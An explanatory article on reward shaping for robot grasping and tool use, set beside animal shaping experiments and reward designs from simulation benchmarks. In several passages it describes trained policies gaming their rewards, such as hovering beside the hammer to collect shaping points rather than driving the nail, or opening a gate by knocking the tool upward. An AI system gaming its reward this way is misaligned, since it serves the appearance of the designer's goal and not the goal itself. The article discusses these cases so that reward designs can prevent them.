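# Reward shaping for grasping and tool use, and whether the trained learner knows the goal

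## Rewards, shaping and the difference between a routine and a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Reward shaping means rewarding the learner for intermediate steps in a task as well as for finishing it. Engineers use it mainly where an untrained learner would almost never finish the task by chance, as is usual for robots that have to grasp objects and use tools. The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In both fields, a learner that performs well after shaping may be responding to the purpose of the task, or it may only be repeating the movements that earned the reward.

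As an example, a robot arm on a workbench has to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a wooden board until the nail's head is level with the wood. The hammer lies 40 centimetres from the arm's gripper, and the nail stands in the board with its head 30 millimetres above the surface.

The *state* is everything about this scene that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the hammer and the height of the nail. Cameras and sensors usually capture only part of the state, called the *observation*. An *action* is one command to the motors, for example a target speed for each joint and a width for the gripper. This arm receives 20 actions a second. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action from the observation. In most current robots it is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with numbers that are adjusted during training.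 Before training, the numbers are random and the arm just twitches and waves about. An *episode* is one attempt. It begins with a starting arrangement of arm, hammer and nail, and ends when the nail is flush or after 10 seconds (200 actions). Then a person, or a script in a simulator, puts everything back.

After each action a piece of software written by the designer computes the reward, a single number. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, and training tries to increase it. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, by means of a *discount factor* slightly below 1, written γ:

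G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 when the nail becomes flush. An arm that finishes on its 100th action has a return of 0.99⁹⁹, about 0.37, while an arm that needs all 200 actions has a return of 0.99¹⁹⁹, about 0.14. Because of discounting, finishing sooner gives a higher return, even though the designer wrote no rule about speed.

A reward of 1 for a driven nail and 0 for everything else is a *sparse reward* because the learner receives it only when the task is complete. A *dense reward* comes at many or all steps, usually for apparent progress, such as a shrinking distance between gripper and hammer.

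### Why a sparse reward gives an untrained robot nothing to learn from

The sparse reward has the merit of paying for exactly what the designer wants. The difficulty comes at the start of training. Divide the job into four stages: the gripper reaches the handle, closes firmly on it, carries the hammer head to a point above the nail, and strikes straight and hard enough to drive the nail in. Suppose that random movement achieves each stage in 1 attempt in 100, which is generous, and that the stages are independent. The chance of all four in a single attempt is then

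0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. At 10 seconds an attempt, 100 million attempts take about 32 years without a pause. A thousand simulated arms working side by side at the same speed would need nearly 12 days, on average, to produce one success between them. A project that gave up after a million attempts would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any success at all. The stages of a real job are not independent, of course, since an arm without a hammer cannot strike with it. The multiplication still holds if 1 in 100 is the chance of each stage once the earlier ones have succeeded.

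The failures along the way do not help, because they all have the same return, zero. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and after every action they correct it by a fraction of the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. If all the estimates start at zero and all the rewards are zero, δ is zero every time and nothing changes. An attempt in which the arm lifted the hammer and just missed the nail counts for no more than one in which it hit the bench. Even a first success would, under this rule, raise only the estimate for the state just before the final blow. Further successes have to raise the estimates for earlier states, back to the first reach. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, called the chance that a random policy reaches the goal of a complex task potentially "vanishingly small", and described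 shaping as the widely used remedy.

Suppose a dense reward adds 0.1 for every centimetre the gripper moves closer to the handle and subtracts 0.1 for every centimetre it moves away. One random attempt ends 10 centimetres closer and another ends 5 centimetres further away. Both score zero under the sparse reward, but under the dense reward, ignoring the discount, the first scores +1 and the second −0.5, so the algorithm can make the better movements more likely.

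Martin tested this general kind of reward on a simulated robot, a five-jointed arm on a balancing two-wheeled base, which had to bring its hand to a given position. The reward depended on the squared error in each joint angle, so every movement changed it. After three or four simulated minutes the arm could stay up without hitting itself or its base, and by half an hour it reached most targets from most starting positions. The reward was not solely responsible for this result, because Martin's algorithm also learned a model of how the arm moves. The task also covered only reaching, which is the first part of hammering.

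Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explained the gain in speed by the "reward horizon", the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value. With the sparse reward, the value of the hammer arm's first movement may remain unknown for 200 actions, whereas a reward for approach gives an estimate at once. Laud tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker. After 10,000 practice episodes, the walker with added rewards averaged more than 10 metres, against less than 8 for a walker without them, and it had passed the best unshaped result after 2,000. But Laud's definition requires an accurate estimate, and a reward for approach may not give one. A gripper that reaches the handle with its fingers shut earns the reward for closeness but is hardly nearer to a grasp.

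### Two meanings of shaping

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "shaping" for a way of teaching an animal to do something it would rarely do unprompted. The trainer keeps the same reward, typically food, but raises the standard for earning it. With the hammer, the trainer would at first reward any turn towards it, then only touching it, and then only gripping the handle.

A robot designer more often leaves the standard where it is and adds to the reward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, write the general form as

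R′ = R + F,

where R is the reward for the task itself and F is the shaping reward, an extra amount that can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. For the hammer, F might contain one term for closeness to the handle, another for a firm grip and another for holding the hammer head above the nail. Usually all these terms apply together from the first episode to the last. The payment for a hand near the handle is therefore still on offer in the ten-thousandth episode, long after the arm has learned to reach, whereas Skinner's trainer would have withdrawn it.

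Engineers can also make a task gradually harder, which is closer to Skinner's method. An engineer could begin with the hammer already in the gripper and the nail almost flush, then move the starting point back as the arm improves, keeping the reward sparse throughout. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, distinguished this method from adding intermediate rewards and noted that researchers had called both "shaping". They saw drawbacks in each. What a learner gains from easier versions of one task does not generally carry over to other tasks. Intermediate rewards take a good deal of engineering effort and can change which behaviour is best. The term "reward shaping" normally refers to the added rewards. The reference-work entry *Reward Shaping* defines it as a technique, inspired by animal training, that uses supplemental rewards to make a problem easier to learn.

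The term "shaping" entered machine learning in the early 1990s. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto proposed shaping in 1992 as a way to accelerate reinforcement learning. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used it to train small mobile robots in behaviours chosen in advance. *Robot shaping* (Colombetti, 1994) reported that results from simulation carried over smoothly to real machines, and that training worked best when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. Dorigo and Colombetti's later book, *Robot shaping: an experiment in behavior engineering* (1998), acknowledged experimental psychology as the source of the term. The trainer could also be software. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, describes a "reinforcement program" that produces the evaluations from which the robot learns.

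Mataric's *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) brought the word "shaping" closer to its current engineering meaning. As Harutyunyan and colleagues put it, shaping now meant designing a more complex reward function. In Mataric's experiments, several robots learned a foraging task. According to Laud, Mataric enriched their reward by reinforcing several goals and by adding "progress estimators", which give credit for partial progress.

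Other roboticists stayed closer to the psychology of conditioning. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, used successive approximations to teach a mobile robot several distinct tasks, all developed from the same built-in behaviour. Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, observed that animals learned far more complicated behaviour through conditioning than robots of the time did through reinforcement learning. They listed shifting standards for reward among the things robot learning lacked. In simulation, their own model learned a standard memory test for rats and monkeys, in which the animal sees a sample and must pick the matching item after a delay. The model learned the task in stages, much as animals do.

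A fixed sum of reward terms also stays the same when the learner settles for a partial solution. An animal trainer can notice when this happens and stop rewarding the partial solution, but a designer who writes the terms in advance has to foresee such solutions, or find them afterwards and rewrite the reward.

### The swing or the nail

If a trained arm drives the nail in 98 episodes out of 100, at least two quite different policies could produce that result. In one, the arm aims at the nail, wherever it is, and stops when the head is flush. In the other, the sight of the bench and hammer triggers a practised swing that lands where the nail has always been.

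If every training episode began with the same arrangement, these two policies may have chosen the same action in every state they encountered. They would then have produced the same movements and rewards, so studying the training record would not distinguish them.

Added reward terms can make the problem worse, because they reward parts of the swing, such as gripping, lifting and aligning, whether or not the nail goes in. But a sparse reward does not remove the problem. In training, the nail goes in after every good swing, so a policy that reliably produces the swing gets the full reward.

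Reinforcement learning theory usually defines the learner's goal as the greatest possible return, so any learner has a goal by definition. In the hammer example, "goal" instead means the result the designer intended, a nail level with the wood. Designers normally switch off the reward calculation after training, and the policy then runs on observations alone. The reward calculation therefore cannot connect the working arm's actions to the designer's goal. If the nail still affects what the arm does, it does so through the policy.

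The two policies behave differently when something changes, such as when someone moves the nail 10 centimetres to the left, sets out a nail that is already flush, or swaps the steel hammer head for a foam one. A policy built around the swing may go on hammering regardless. This suggests a working definition of *goal understanding* as behaviour that changes suitably, without new training, when the goal, the tool's function or the effect of an action changes. A *learned routine* is behaviour tied to the situations in which it earned reward, and it continues when it no longer serves the goal. Psychologists make much the same distinction between goal-directed action and habit, and test for it in rats by making a food reward worthless and watching whether the rats still work for it.

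The definition includes "without new training" because a thousand further rewarded attempts would teach almost any arm to hit the nail in its new place. "Suitably" means the tester must decide beforehand what change would be suitable. If the nail is already flush, for example, the arm should leave the hammer alone. Failure does not always show that the arm has learned a routine, since it may miss a moved nail because its camera cannot pick the nail out against the darker wood.

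A successful test can also leave doubt about whether the arm knows the goal. An arm that practised on nails in hundreds of positions will probably hit a nail placed between those positions, and a sceptic could fairly call that a routine with a wide range. Changes unlike anything in training are therefore more informative than small variations on it. The same arm can also pass one test and fail another. For instance, it may follow the nail to a new place on the board but keep hammering after the head is flush. Whether the arm appears to know the goal may therefore depend on the kind of change tested.

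The definition concerns what an animal or a machine does when its circumstances change, and it applies equally to a rat, a crow and a robot arm. It is not a test of consciousness, because an arm could meet it without having any experience, and an animal that failed to meet it could still have experiences.

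## How trainers shape an animal to handle objects and tools

An animal trainer begins with something the animal already does. A hungry pigeon rarely pecks at a particular spot on the wall of its cage, but it often turns around, sometimes towards the spot. Skinner gave the bird food when it turned slightly in the right direction, wherever in the cage it was standing. Once it was making such turns often, he withheld the food until the bird also moved a little towards the spot. He then rewarded positions closer and closer to the spot, then small forward movements of the head, and finally only contact between beak and spot. Psychologists call this method *successive approximation*. It works only because behaviour varies. A bird that often turns towards the spot will sometimes also take a step towards it, which the trainer can then reward.

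The food must come at once, because it tends to strengthen whatever the animal was doing just before. If the grain takes three seconds to arrive, the pigeon may have turned away again, and the trainer will have rewarded turning away. Trainers get around the delay with a brief signal, often a click. They repeatedly click and then feed the animal, until it looks for food as soon as it hears the sound. The click is now a *conditioned reinforcer*, a signal that acts as a reward because food has regularly followed it. The trainer can use it to mark the exact moment the animal touches or grips an object.

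The food can even be some distance from the object the animal handles. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a chicken that played a kind of baseball. The chicken pulled a loop at one end of a cage about 4 feet long, and the loop swung a small bat. If the ball reached the back fence, a feeder operated at the far end of the cage, and the chicken ran there to eat when it heard the sound. Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained animals commercially for museums, fairs and television, and by then they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

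Once the signal is in place, the trainer has to decide when to raise the standard and by how much. If a step is too large, the animal gets no reward and the behaviour built so far begins to die out, which psychologists call *extinction*. Steps that are too small prolong training and give the animal a lot of practice at a version of the behaviour it will later have to give up.

Researchers often follow fixed rules when they train an animal to use a tool. *Training of Motion Control May Not Improve Tool-Manipulation Ability in Rats* describes an eight-phase course for teaching rats to pull a small rake. At first, a rat earned a piece of cereal just for touching the rake with its paw, nose or mouth. The requirements then increased in stages.

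*Tool-Use Training in a Species of Rodent* (Okanoya, Tokimoto and colleagues, 2008) describes training degus, rodents weighing about 200 grams, to pull in pieces of sunflower seed with a rake. A degu moved up to the hardest arrangement after five or more successes and went back to the easier one after three failures in a row. The experimenters also mixed easy sessions with difficult ones to keep the animals trying.

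### Forward and backward chaining

Successive approximation produces one act at a time. To get a sequence, the trainer joins several acts into a *chain*. In forward chaining, the trainer rewards the first act until the animal learns it, then gives the reward only if the animal also does the next one. The Brelands taught a raccoon this way. They gave it food for picking up a coin, and later only for picking up the coin and dropping it into a metal box.

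In backward chaining, the trainer teaches the last act first. In another of the Brelands' displays, a chicken had to pull a rubber loop, which released a plastic capsule onto a slide, and then peck the capsule off the end so that it reached the customer. The Brelands taught the peck first, placing the capsules on the slide themselves, and added the loop later. Food therefore followed the peck throughout training. When the loop was added, the chicken had already learned that pecking a capsule on the slide brought food, so the arrival of a capsule could itself reward the pull. With the hammer, backward chaining would start with the final blow on a nail that is almost flush, whereas forward chaining would start with the grip.

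### Teaching a macaque to use a rake

Japanese macaques rarely use tools in the wild. In the 1990s Atsushi Iriki and colleagues in Tokyo began training them to pull in food with a rake, mainly to see what happened in the brain as the skill developed.

The monkey sits in a chair at a table with food just out of reach, and an experimenter hands it the rake. At first the food lies close to the near side of the blade, so a straight pull brings it in. The experimenter then lengthens the pull, and next places the food to one side, so the monkey has to swing the rake across before pulling. Finally, the experimenter places the food beyond the blade, and the monkey must push the rake out, around the food and back.

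Training a macaque to use a tool takes about two weeks. Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues (2001), in *Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons*, reported that figure for all four of their monkeys and said it was common among animals whose learning Ishibashi and colleagues had analysed closely. Maravita and Iriki, in *Tools for the body (schema)*, wrote that over thirty macaques had been trained and that training took two weeks, "never less", but Yamazaki and Iriki (2017), in *Behavioural, Cognitive and Neuronal Changes in the Acquisition of Tool Use*, later gave the usual time as under two weeks. Okanoya and colleagues cite about 2,600 trials for macaques, at 160 to 250 a day. Their degus needed about 2,500 trials but did only 35 to 45 a day, so they took far longer.

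An experimenter who teaches rake use by moving the food does not have to decide when to stop rewarding an earlier step, which is one of the harder decisions in shaping. Skinner had to judge when to stop giving grain for a mere turn of the head. With the rake, a straight pull no longer brings in the food once it lies to one side, because the blade misses it.

The animal can still struggle with the change. When the experimenters first moved the seed to the side, most of the degus made one pull, missed, and gave up. Their success rate fell to about 40 per cent. With more training they kept hold of the rake after a miss and began to wiggle it around the seed, and from about the thirtieth session they succeeded more often. They then settled on two separate movements, one across and one back. In three of the five animals these occasionally merged into a single smooth sweep, much like that of a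 well-trained macaque. The experimenters rewarded the degus only for getting the seed and did not need to reward smoothness separately.

The right step size depends on the species. According to Yamazaki and Iriki, common marmosets, small South American monkeys with less dexterous hands, took about 10,000 trials and nearly a year to learn to use a rake, even with a handle added to it and the training divided into smaller steps. *Neural changes in the primate brain* describes the first step, in which the food sits just inside the head of the rake so that any accidental tug on the handle brings it in. The marmoset must then succeed three times in a row without help before moving to the next step.

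How much of the task is new also matters. Yamazaki and Iriki describe how macaques learned to search for hidden food by watching a screen while using a rake with a small camera in its shaft. The laboratory had earlier tried to move one monkey almost directly from the ordinary rake to a screen. After more than three months, it chose the right one of three openings only about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The same monkey succeeded after the trainers added a series of mirrors between the two stages, beginning with one on the tip of the rake. One monkey's success is weak evidence, especially since it had also had months of extra practice, but a second monkey, new to the laboratory, learned through the same series.

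Trainers also have to choose how much to vary the objects and their positions. Always putting food in the same place makes early success likely, but the animal could then succeed with one fixed arm movement. The macaque trainers began with a narrow range of placements and widened it until the monkey could fetch food from anywhere on the table. In the rat experiment, the rake's position alternated between left and right. Neither group varied everything; a monkey that has used only one rake on one table, for example, has had no practice with a bent rake or a slippery floor.

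The training changes the brain. *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996) describes cells that respond both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the monkey was using the rake, many of these cells responded to things seen anywhere along its length. Maravita and Iriki add that just holding the rake did not have this effect. So the monkey's brain represents the rake in use rather like a longer arm. This does not settle whether the monkey knows what a rake is for, because a well-drilled routine might produce the same change.

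### Raccoons, pigs and instinctive drift

The Brelands wanted a display of a raccoon putting money in a piggy bank, so they trained one to drop coins into a box for food. The raccoon picked up its first coin easily but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands asked for two coins at a time, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing grew worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands had to give up the display.

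Pigs at first did well at carrying large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. But over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down. It would repeatedly drop the coin on the way, push it with its snout (called rooting), and toss it in the air. In the end a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and was not earning enough to eat. The Brelands suspected that it was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier only strengthened the rooting.

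They called this *instinctive drift*. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. Once the animals closely associated the coin with eating, they handled it like food. Poor training might explain the raccoon's failure, since it ran into trouble as soon as the task became harder, but it explains the pigs' failure less easily because they had already mastered the job. The pigs also got less food by behaving this way, whereas a robot that exploits a loophole in its reward gets more reward.

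The Brelands, who were working trainers, chose the paper's examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures and gave few counts, so the paper shows that drift happens but not how often. In the capsule display, one of the few cases with a figure, at least 20 per cent of the chickens failed. These birds dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, as a chicken might treat a seed pod or an insect. Almost none had done this while the Brelands were placing the capsules by hand. The trouble started when the capsules rolled down the slide, so an act the birds had performed correctly on its own broke down after it became part of a chain.

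Many behaviourists disliked the argument. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalled that psychologists and biologists interested in species differences had welcomed it, while critical behaviour analysts, including Skinner at first, thought the couple were abandoning the field. They kept using conditioning, but concluded that a trainer must also know how the species makes its living. Sometimes they could use the drift. When they tried to teach chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, more than half began to scratch at it vigorously, so they added a jukebox tune and exhibited a dancing chicken. The bird only had to stay on the platform to be fed, but it might make over 10,000 needless scratches in a working day of about three hours.

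### Rewards that come whatever the animal does

The Brelands expected their colleagues to call the dancing chicken superstitious. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner had described giving hungry pigeons five seconds at a food hopper every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals clear enough for two observers to count. One turned anticlockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

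Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. After he switched off the clock that delivered the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before this ritual nearly died out. The hop came back when he restarted the clock, but after a second extinction the same bird took up a walking routine instead, as one would expect if the rituals arose by chance.

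In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the birds did during each second between feeds. Soon after eating, the birds performed what the paper calls *interim activities*, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping their wings or pacing along the wall. As the next feed approached, each bird changed to a single act, the *terminal response*, and kept it up until the food came. The interim activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward could not easily account for them. Some of the more striking rituals Skinner reported may have been interim activities.

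The terminal response was a greater problem for Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening. They were also doing this most often when the food arrived, so by Skinner's account the behavior should have become stronger. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped and began pecking at the wall around the feeder. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that food arriving at a predictable time had brought on feeding movements in advance, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They did not think this explained every case, since one bird kept its head in the opening until they changed the feeding schedule.

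Later work supported their doubts about Skinner but not the importance they gave to pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons every 15 seconds in a larger chamber. Within two sessions all four were bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and bumping the feeder wall with their breasts, but none pecked it. If these rituals had arisen by chance, each bird should have developed a different one. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, their pigeons circled it instead, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. They concluded that frequent food triggers parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings help determine which parts. Deliberate rewards could alter these patterns only to a limited extent.

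Skinner held his position in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he was "quite sure" of the original observation and had repeated it many times, often in front of an audience. But the dispute was over what caused the pigeons' rituals, not whether they developed them. The second-by-second records and the similarities between birds are better evidence of the cause than another demonstration.

A trainer may contribute less to an animal's finished performance than it appears. In one version of their experiment, Staddon and Simmelhag required pigeons to peck a lighted key to get food. The birds behaved much as they had when food came regardless of what they did, and pecked no faster. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement may have done little more than determine where the birds pecked.

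## How to write a reward for a robot that grasps and uses a tool

A robot's designer, unlike an animal trainer, has to write down in advance what counts as success, what counts as progress, and how much reward each gets.

### Defining success and measuring progress

The designer should define success first, since the other reward terms exist only to lead the arm towards it. Software must be able to check for success after every action. For the hammer arm, the obvious check is whether the nail's head is less than 1 millimetre above the wood. A nail bent flat against the board might pass too, so the designer should also check that the nail is upright. An arm that pushes the nail in with its gripper would pass both checks, so if the designer wants the arm to use the hammer, the software must also check what touched the nail.

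ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, separates the success check from the dense reward. In its example, a robot pushes a cube across a table and succeeds when the cube is within a set distance of the centre of a target. The simulator runs the check after every action and ends the episode on success. Designers can also add a failure check, for instance to detect when the cube has fallen off the table and the robot can no longer succeed. Because the dense reward is separate code, they can rewrite it and still compare the resulting policies' success rates under the same check.

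Next, the designer picks something to measure for each stage of the task: reaching, grasping, moving and using the tool. Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* documents a standard simulated version of the hammer task, in which a five-fingered hand must pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. At every step, the dense reward subtracts 0.1 points for each metre between the palm and the hammer, 1 point for each metre between the hammer's head and the nail's head, and 10 points for each metre of nail still sticking out. Grasping is harder to measure because a hand can touch a handle without holding it. The benchmark uses the hammer's height instead, adding 2 points while the hammer is more than 4 centimetres up. It also adds 25 points when the nail's head is within 2 centimetres of the board and 75 when it is within 1 centimetre.

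With these sizes, only the success check clearly separates a nearly driven nail from a fully driven one. Under the dense reward, a nail sticking out 9 millimetres gets the same 75 points as a flush nail and loses only 0.09 for the part still showing.

A designer can also measure a grasp by contact. *DexDrummer* (2026), which trains a robot hand to play the drums, gives the hand a reward of roughly exp(−1/n), where n is the number of fingertips touching the stick. The reward is 0.37 for one fingertip, 0.61 for two and 0.82 for all five, so the later fingers add little. A separate term rewards the hand for placing its thumb and index finger where the stick can pivot between them.

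### Making later stages wait for earlier ones

In the Adroit task, the distance between hammer and nail affects the reward from the first step, so pushing the hammer along the table towards the board raises it slightly even without a grasp. Designers can prevent this with a *gate*, which multiplies a later reward term by 1 while an earlier condition holds and by 0 otherwise. In *DexDrummer*, the term for moving the stick along its planned path counts only while the hand is grasping the stick. That term has twice the weight of either grasp term, so once the hand holds the stick, moving it correctly earns the most reward.

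A *staged reward* has several gates in a row. robosuite, another collection of simulated robot tasks, uses one for picking up an object and putting it in a bin. At each step the robot can earn up to 0.1 for reaching towards the object, 0.35 for grasping it, between 0.35 and 0.5 for lifting it, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for holding it near the bin. Lifting counts only if the robot has grasped the object, and approaching the bin counts only if the robot has lifted the object. The robot receives the highest of these amounts, not their sum, and it receives 1 when the object is in the bin.

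The same scale would work for the hammer arm, with the nail in place of the bin. Each stage gives at least as much reward as the one before, and if the arm drops the hammer, its reward immediately falls back to 0.1 or less.

### How large the bonus for finishing must be

Suppose the hammer arm receives 1 point at every step for keeping its gripper near the hammer, and a bonus of 50 when the nail is flush, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that stays near the hammer and never finishes collects

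1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

An arm that finishes after 20 such steps collects 20 rewards, worth 18.2 after discounting, and then the bonus, worth 50 × 0.99²⁰ = 40.9, for a total of about 59. A learner that maximises its return will wait beside the hammer, because waiting gives a higher return than driving the nail.

The bonus must exceed 100 for finishing to earn more than waiting, however long the arm has already waited, because from any step onwards further waiting is worth 100 and finishing at once is worth the bonus. A time limit lowers this threshold. With 180 of its 200 actions left, the hammer arm can earn only about 84 by waiting. Steps without reward raise the threshold. If the last 50 steps of the job earned nothing, the bonus would have to exceed 100 / 0.99⁵⁰, or about 165.

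Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a general rule. They set the bonus for success at

10 × T × max(B, 1),

where T is the greatest number of steps in an episode and B is the sum of the positive shaping terms at the final step. If none of those terms was ever larger earlier on, the learner has collected at most T × B along the way, so the bonus is at least ten times as much. In their 1,000-step episodes, a payment of 1 per step leads to a bonus of 10,000, a hundred times what waiting is worth at a discount of 0.99.

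The rule was tested on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulation, where a dot had to grasp a block and lift, slide or place it. For each task, a language model wrote ten rewards with the rule and ten without it, and ten learners were trained on each reward. The learners whose rewards followed the rule solved all three tasks consistently, and the others were much less reliable.

Another solution is to let the episode continue after success. Episodes in robosuite last a fixed number of steps, so a robot that finishes early earns 1 at every remaining step, while one that hovers beside the bin earns at most 0.7 per step. The same rewards would fail in a simulator that stopped at success, because hovering could earn up to 70 in total and finishing would earn only 1. A designer who copies a reward from one simulator to another therefore has to check how episodes end. ManiSkill recommends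 dividing every term by the largest possible reward because such rewards are often easier to learn from, but this does not solve the problem, since it shrinks the rewards for hovering and finishing by the same factor.

The shaping terms also have to be in proportion to one another. Turcato and colleagues trained a dot to move to a target, with a reward equal to a bonus minus the dot's distance from the target. The bonus was for touching an object, and it was constant because the object was always attached to the dot in this test. Bonuses of 1 and 10 ranked all positions the same way, but the learner did markedly worse with 10. They explain that the differences in distance were then tiny compared with the total reward, so the learner could barely tell positions apart.

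### Penalties for rough movement

A learner rewarded only for results may jerk its joints, which wears out the motors in a real robot. Most designers therefore subtract a small penalty for speed from the reward. The Adroit task subtracts 0.01 times the overall speed of the joints. Penalties can also influence how a robot does the job. *DexDrummer* penalises effort and speed in the arm so that the fingers will do more of the drumming.

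An arm can avoid a penalty on movement by keeping still. Early in training, before it has found much reward, keeping still may be the best thing it has tried, so the penalty has to be small compared with the first rewards within reach. Force is harder to penalise because driving a nail requires a hard blow. A penalty on all contact forces would penalise hammering itself, so the designer has to limit the penalty to forces in the wrong place, such as those on the bench.

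### Taking apart the SimToolReal reward

*SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these devices in a reward for a five-fingered hand on a robot arm. The aim was a single policy that could use hammers, brushes, screwdrivers and other tools it had never handled. In simulation, the policy practises picking up a tool-like object, made by joining a random handle to a random head, and moving it to one random *pose* (position and orientation) after another. To use a real tool, the policy receives a series of poses that software has extracted from a video of a person using it. For hammering, reaching these poses means turning the hammer in the hand, lining it up above the nail and swinging it.

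The reward at each step is

r = r_smooth + r_grasp + I × r_goal,

where I is a gate. It is 0 until the tool is 10 centimetres above its starting height, and 1 from then on. An appendix to *SimToolReal* gives the sizes:

| Term | When it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | every step | −0.03 × the sum of the arm's joint speeds, and −0.003 × the sum of the hand's |
| Approach | when the fingertips are closer to the tool than ever before in the episode | 50 per metre gained |
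| Lifting | every step until the tool is 10 cm up | 20 per metre of height |
| Lifting bonus | once, at 10 cm | 300 |
| Progress towards the pose | after lifting, when the tool is closer to the pose than ever before | 200 per metre gained |
| Reaching the pose | after lifting, once for each pose | 1,000 |

The smoothness penalty is small enough not to discourage the first reach. Closing a gap of 40 centimetres earns 20 points. If the arm takes 60 steps (one second) to do this, and its joint speeds add up to 3 radians per second, the penalty totals 5.4 points.

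Unlike the approach and progress terms, the lifting term rewards the robot for staying in one place, so it needs a check that waiting doesn't earn more than continuing the task. A hand that holds the tool just under 10 centimetres earns about 2 points a step, which adds up to at most 200 points with the discount factor of 0.99. Raising the tool slightly higher earns 300 points at once and makes the 1,000-point bonuses available.

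The gate depends only on height, so the hand could also open it by knocking the tool high enough into the air. But if the tool then falls back to the table, the episode ends and the learner loses the chance to reach any poses. Episodes also end if the force on the table exceeds 100 newtons, which discourages violent collisions without a separate penalty.

Both the approach term and the progress term give reward only for beating the closest distance so far. Suppose the hammer starts 30 centimetres from its target pose, moves to 10 centimetres, goes back to 20 and then comes in to 5. The first move is rewarded for 20 centimetres. The retreat brings neither reward nor penalty. The last move is rewarded only for the 5 centimetres past the previous closest distance of 10. The total is 25 centimetres, or 50 points.

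Rewarding every approach without penalising retreats would have given the arm reward for 35 centimetres, and it could have kept collecting more by moving back and forth. A shaping term built from a potential function penalises the retreat, so it would also have given reward for 25 centimetres. With the record-based version, the hand can briefly move the tool away to get a better grip without losing reward. It also gets no reward for holding the tool still near the target, which is the reason Kedia and colleagues give for the design.

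As a result, the same position can earn points on one occasion and none on another, depending on what came before. The network that estimates future returns during training therefore receives the closest distances reached so far as an extra input, but the policy does not.

A reward that measures how far a tool is from its target pose has to combine errors in position and angle. *SimToolReal* does this with four *keypoints*, imaginary points fixed to the tool at corners of a box centred on the handle. The box is 14 centimetres long and 3 centimetres wide and deep. The error is the largest of the four distances between a keypoint and its position in the target pose.

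If the handle is in the right place but points 10 degrees to one side, the largest error is about 1.2 centimetres. Twisting the tool 10 degrees about the length of the handle moves the points by less than 0.4 centimetres. Kedia and colleagues made the box long because most tools mainly have to point the right way. With a hammer, however, the twist also determines whether the face or the side of the head meets the nail.

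During training, the learner receives its 1,000 points when the tool comes within 1 centimetre of the target pose by this measure. It then gets a new target, up to 10 centimetres and 90 degrees from the last one.

### How well the policy used real tools

Kedia and colleagues ran 120 trials on a real robot, five for each of 24 tasks, with 12 tools of six kinds. The score was the percentage of poses in the series that the tool reached to within 2 centimetres, and it averaged about 79 per cent over the 24 tasks. Both erasers scored 100 per cent in every trial. A light claw hammer of 36 grams scored 100 per cent for downward swings and 95.5 per cent for sideways ones, while a rubber mallet of 331 grams scored 84.4 and 77.5 per cent for the same swings. The lowest score was 37.9 per cent, for turning a short screwdriver held upright. In 43.7 per cent of the failures the cameras lost track of the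 tool, and in another 34.5 per cent the hand dropped it.

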